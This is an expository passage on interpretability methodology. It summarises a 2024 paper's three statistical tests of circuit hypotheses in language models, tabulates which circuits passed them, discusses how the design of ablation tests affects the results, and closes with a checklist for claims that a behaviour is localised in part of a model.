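*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) sets three strict tests for a circuit. *Equivalence* requires the circuit alone to beat the full model about as often as the full model beats it. *Independence* requires that, after the circuit is removed, the remaining model's score is unrelated to the intact model's score. *Minimality* requires every connection in the circuit to matter more than a connection added at random.

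They applied these tests to two circuits built by hand into small models and four discovered in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming variables in code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Working out who received an object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
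| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test came from GPT-2 Small, while the other two discovered circuits came from toy models. Circuits in today's much larger chat models may also fail every test.

A circuit that fails a stricter test can still matter more to the model than a random one. In a looser test called *partial necessity*, removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. But the discovered circuits also contained unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the object circuit, and about half of those in the year circuit, with little loss.

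The result of the looser test also depended on the test's design. When the random circuits were drawn from the whole model, and so could include connections from the circuit under test, the code circuit no longer stood out from them. When the replacement activations came from altered prompts, removing either the object circuit or the year circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough evidence to judge the circuit.

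### Checks for a claim of localization

1. Removing the part abolishes the behaviour in full, coherent replies and leaves other abilities largely intact.
2. The effect is larger than the change in labels from sampling the replies again.
3. Removing random parts of the same number, type and magnitude, drawn from outside the chosen set, does much less damage. For quantization, the equivalent is a matched rounding error.
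4. Removing the parts that matter most for other tasks leaves the behaviour in place.
5. The effect appears with more than one kind of replacement activation, at doses that the experimenter has measured.
6. The effect also appears on prompts that the experimenter did not use to choose the part, and a second method of selection finds much the same part.
7. Before ruling out the other parts, the experimenter has removed them in combination and tested whether restoring any of them brings the behaviour back.
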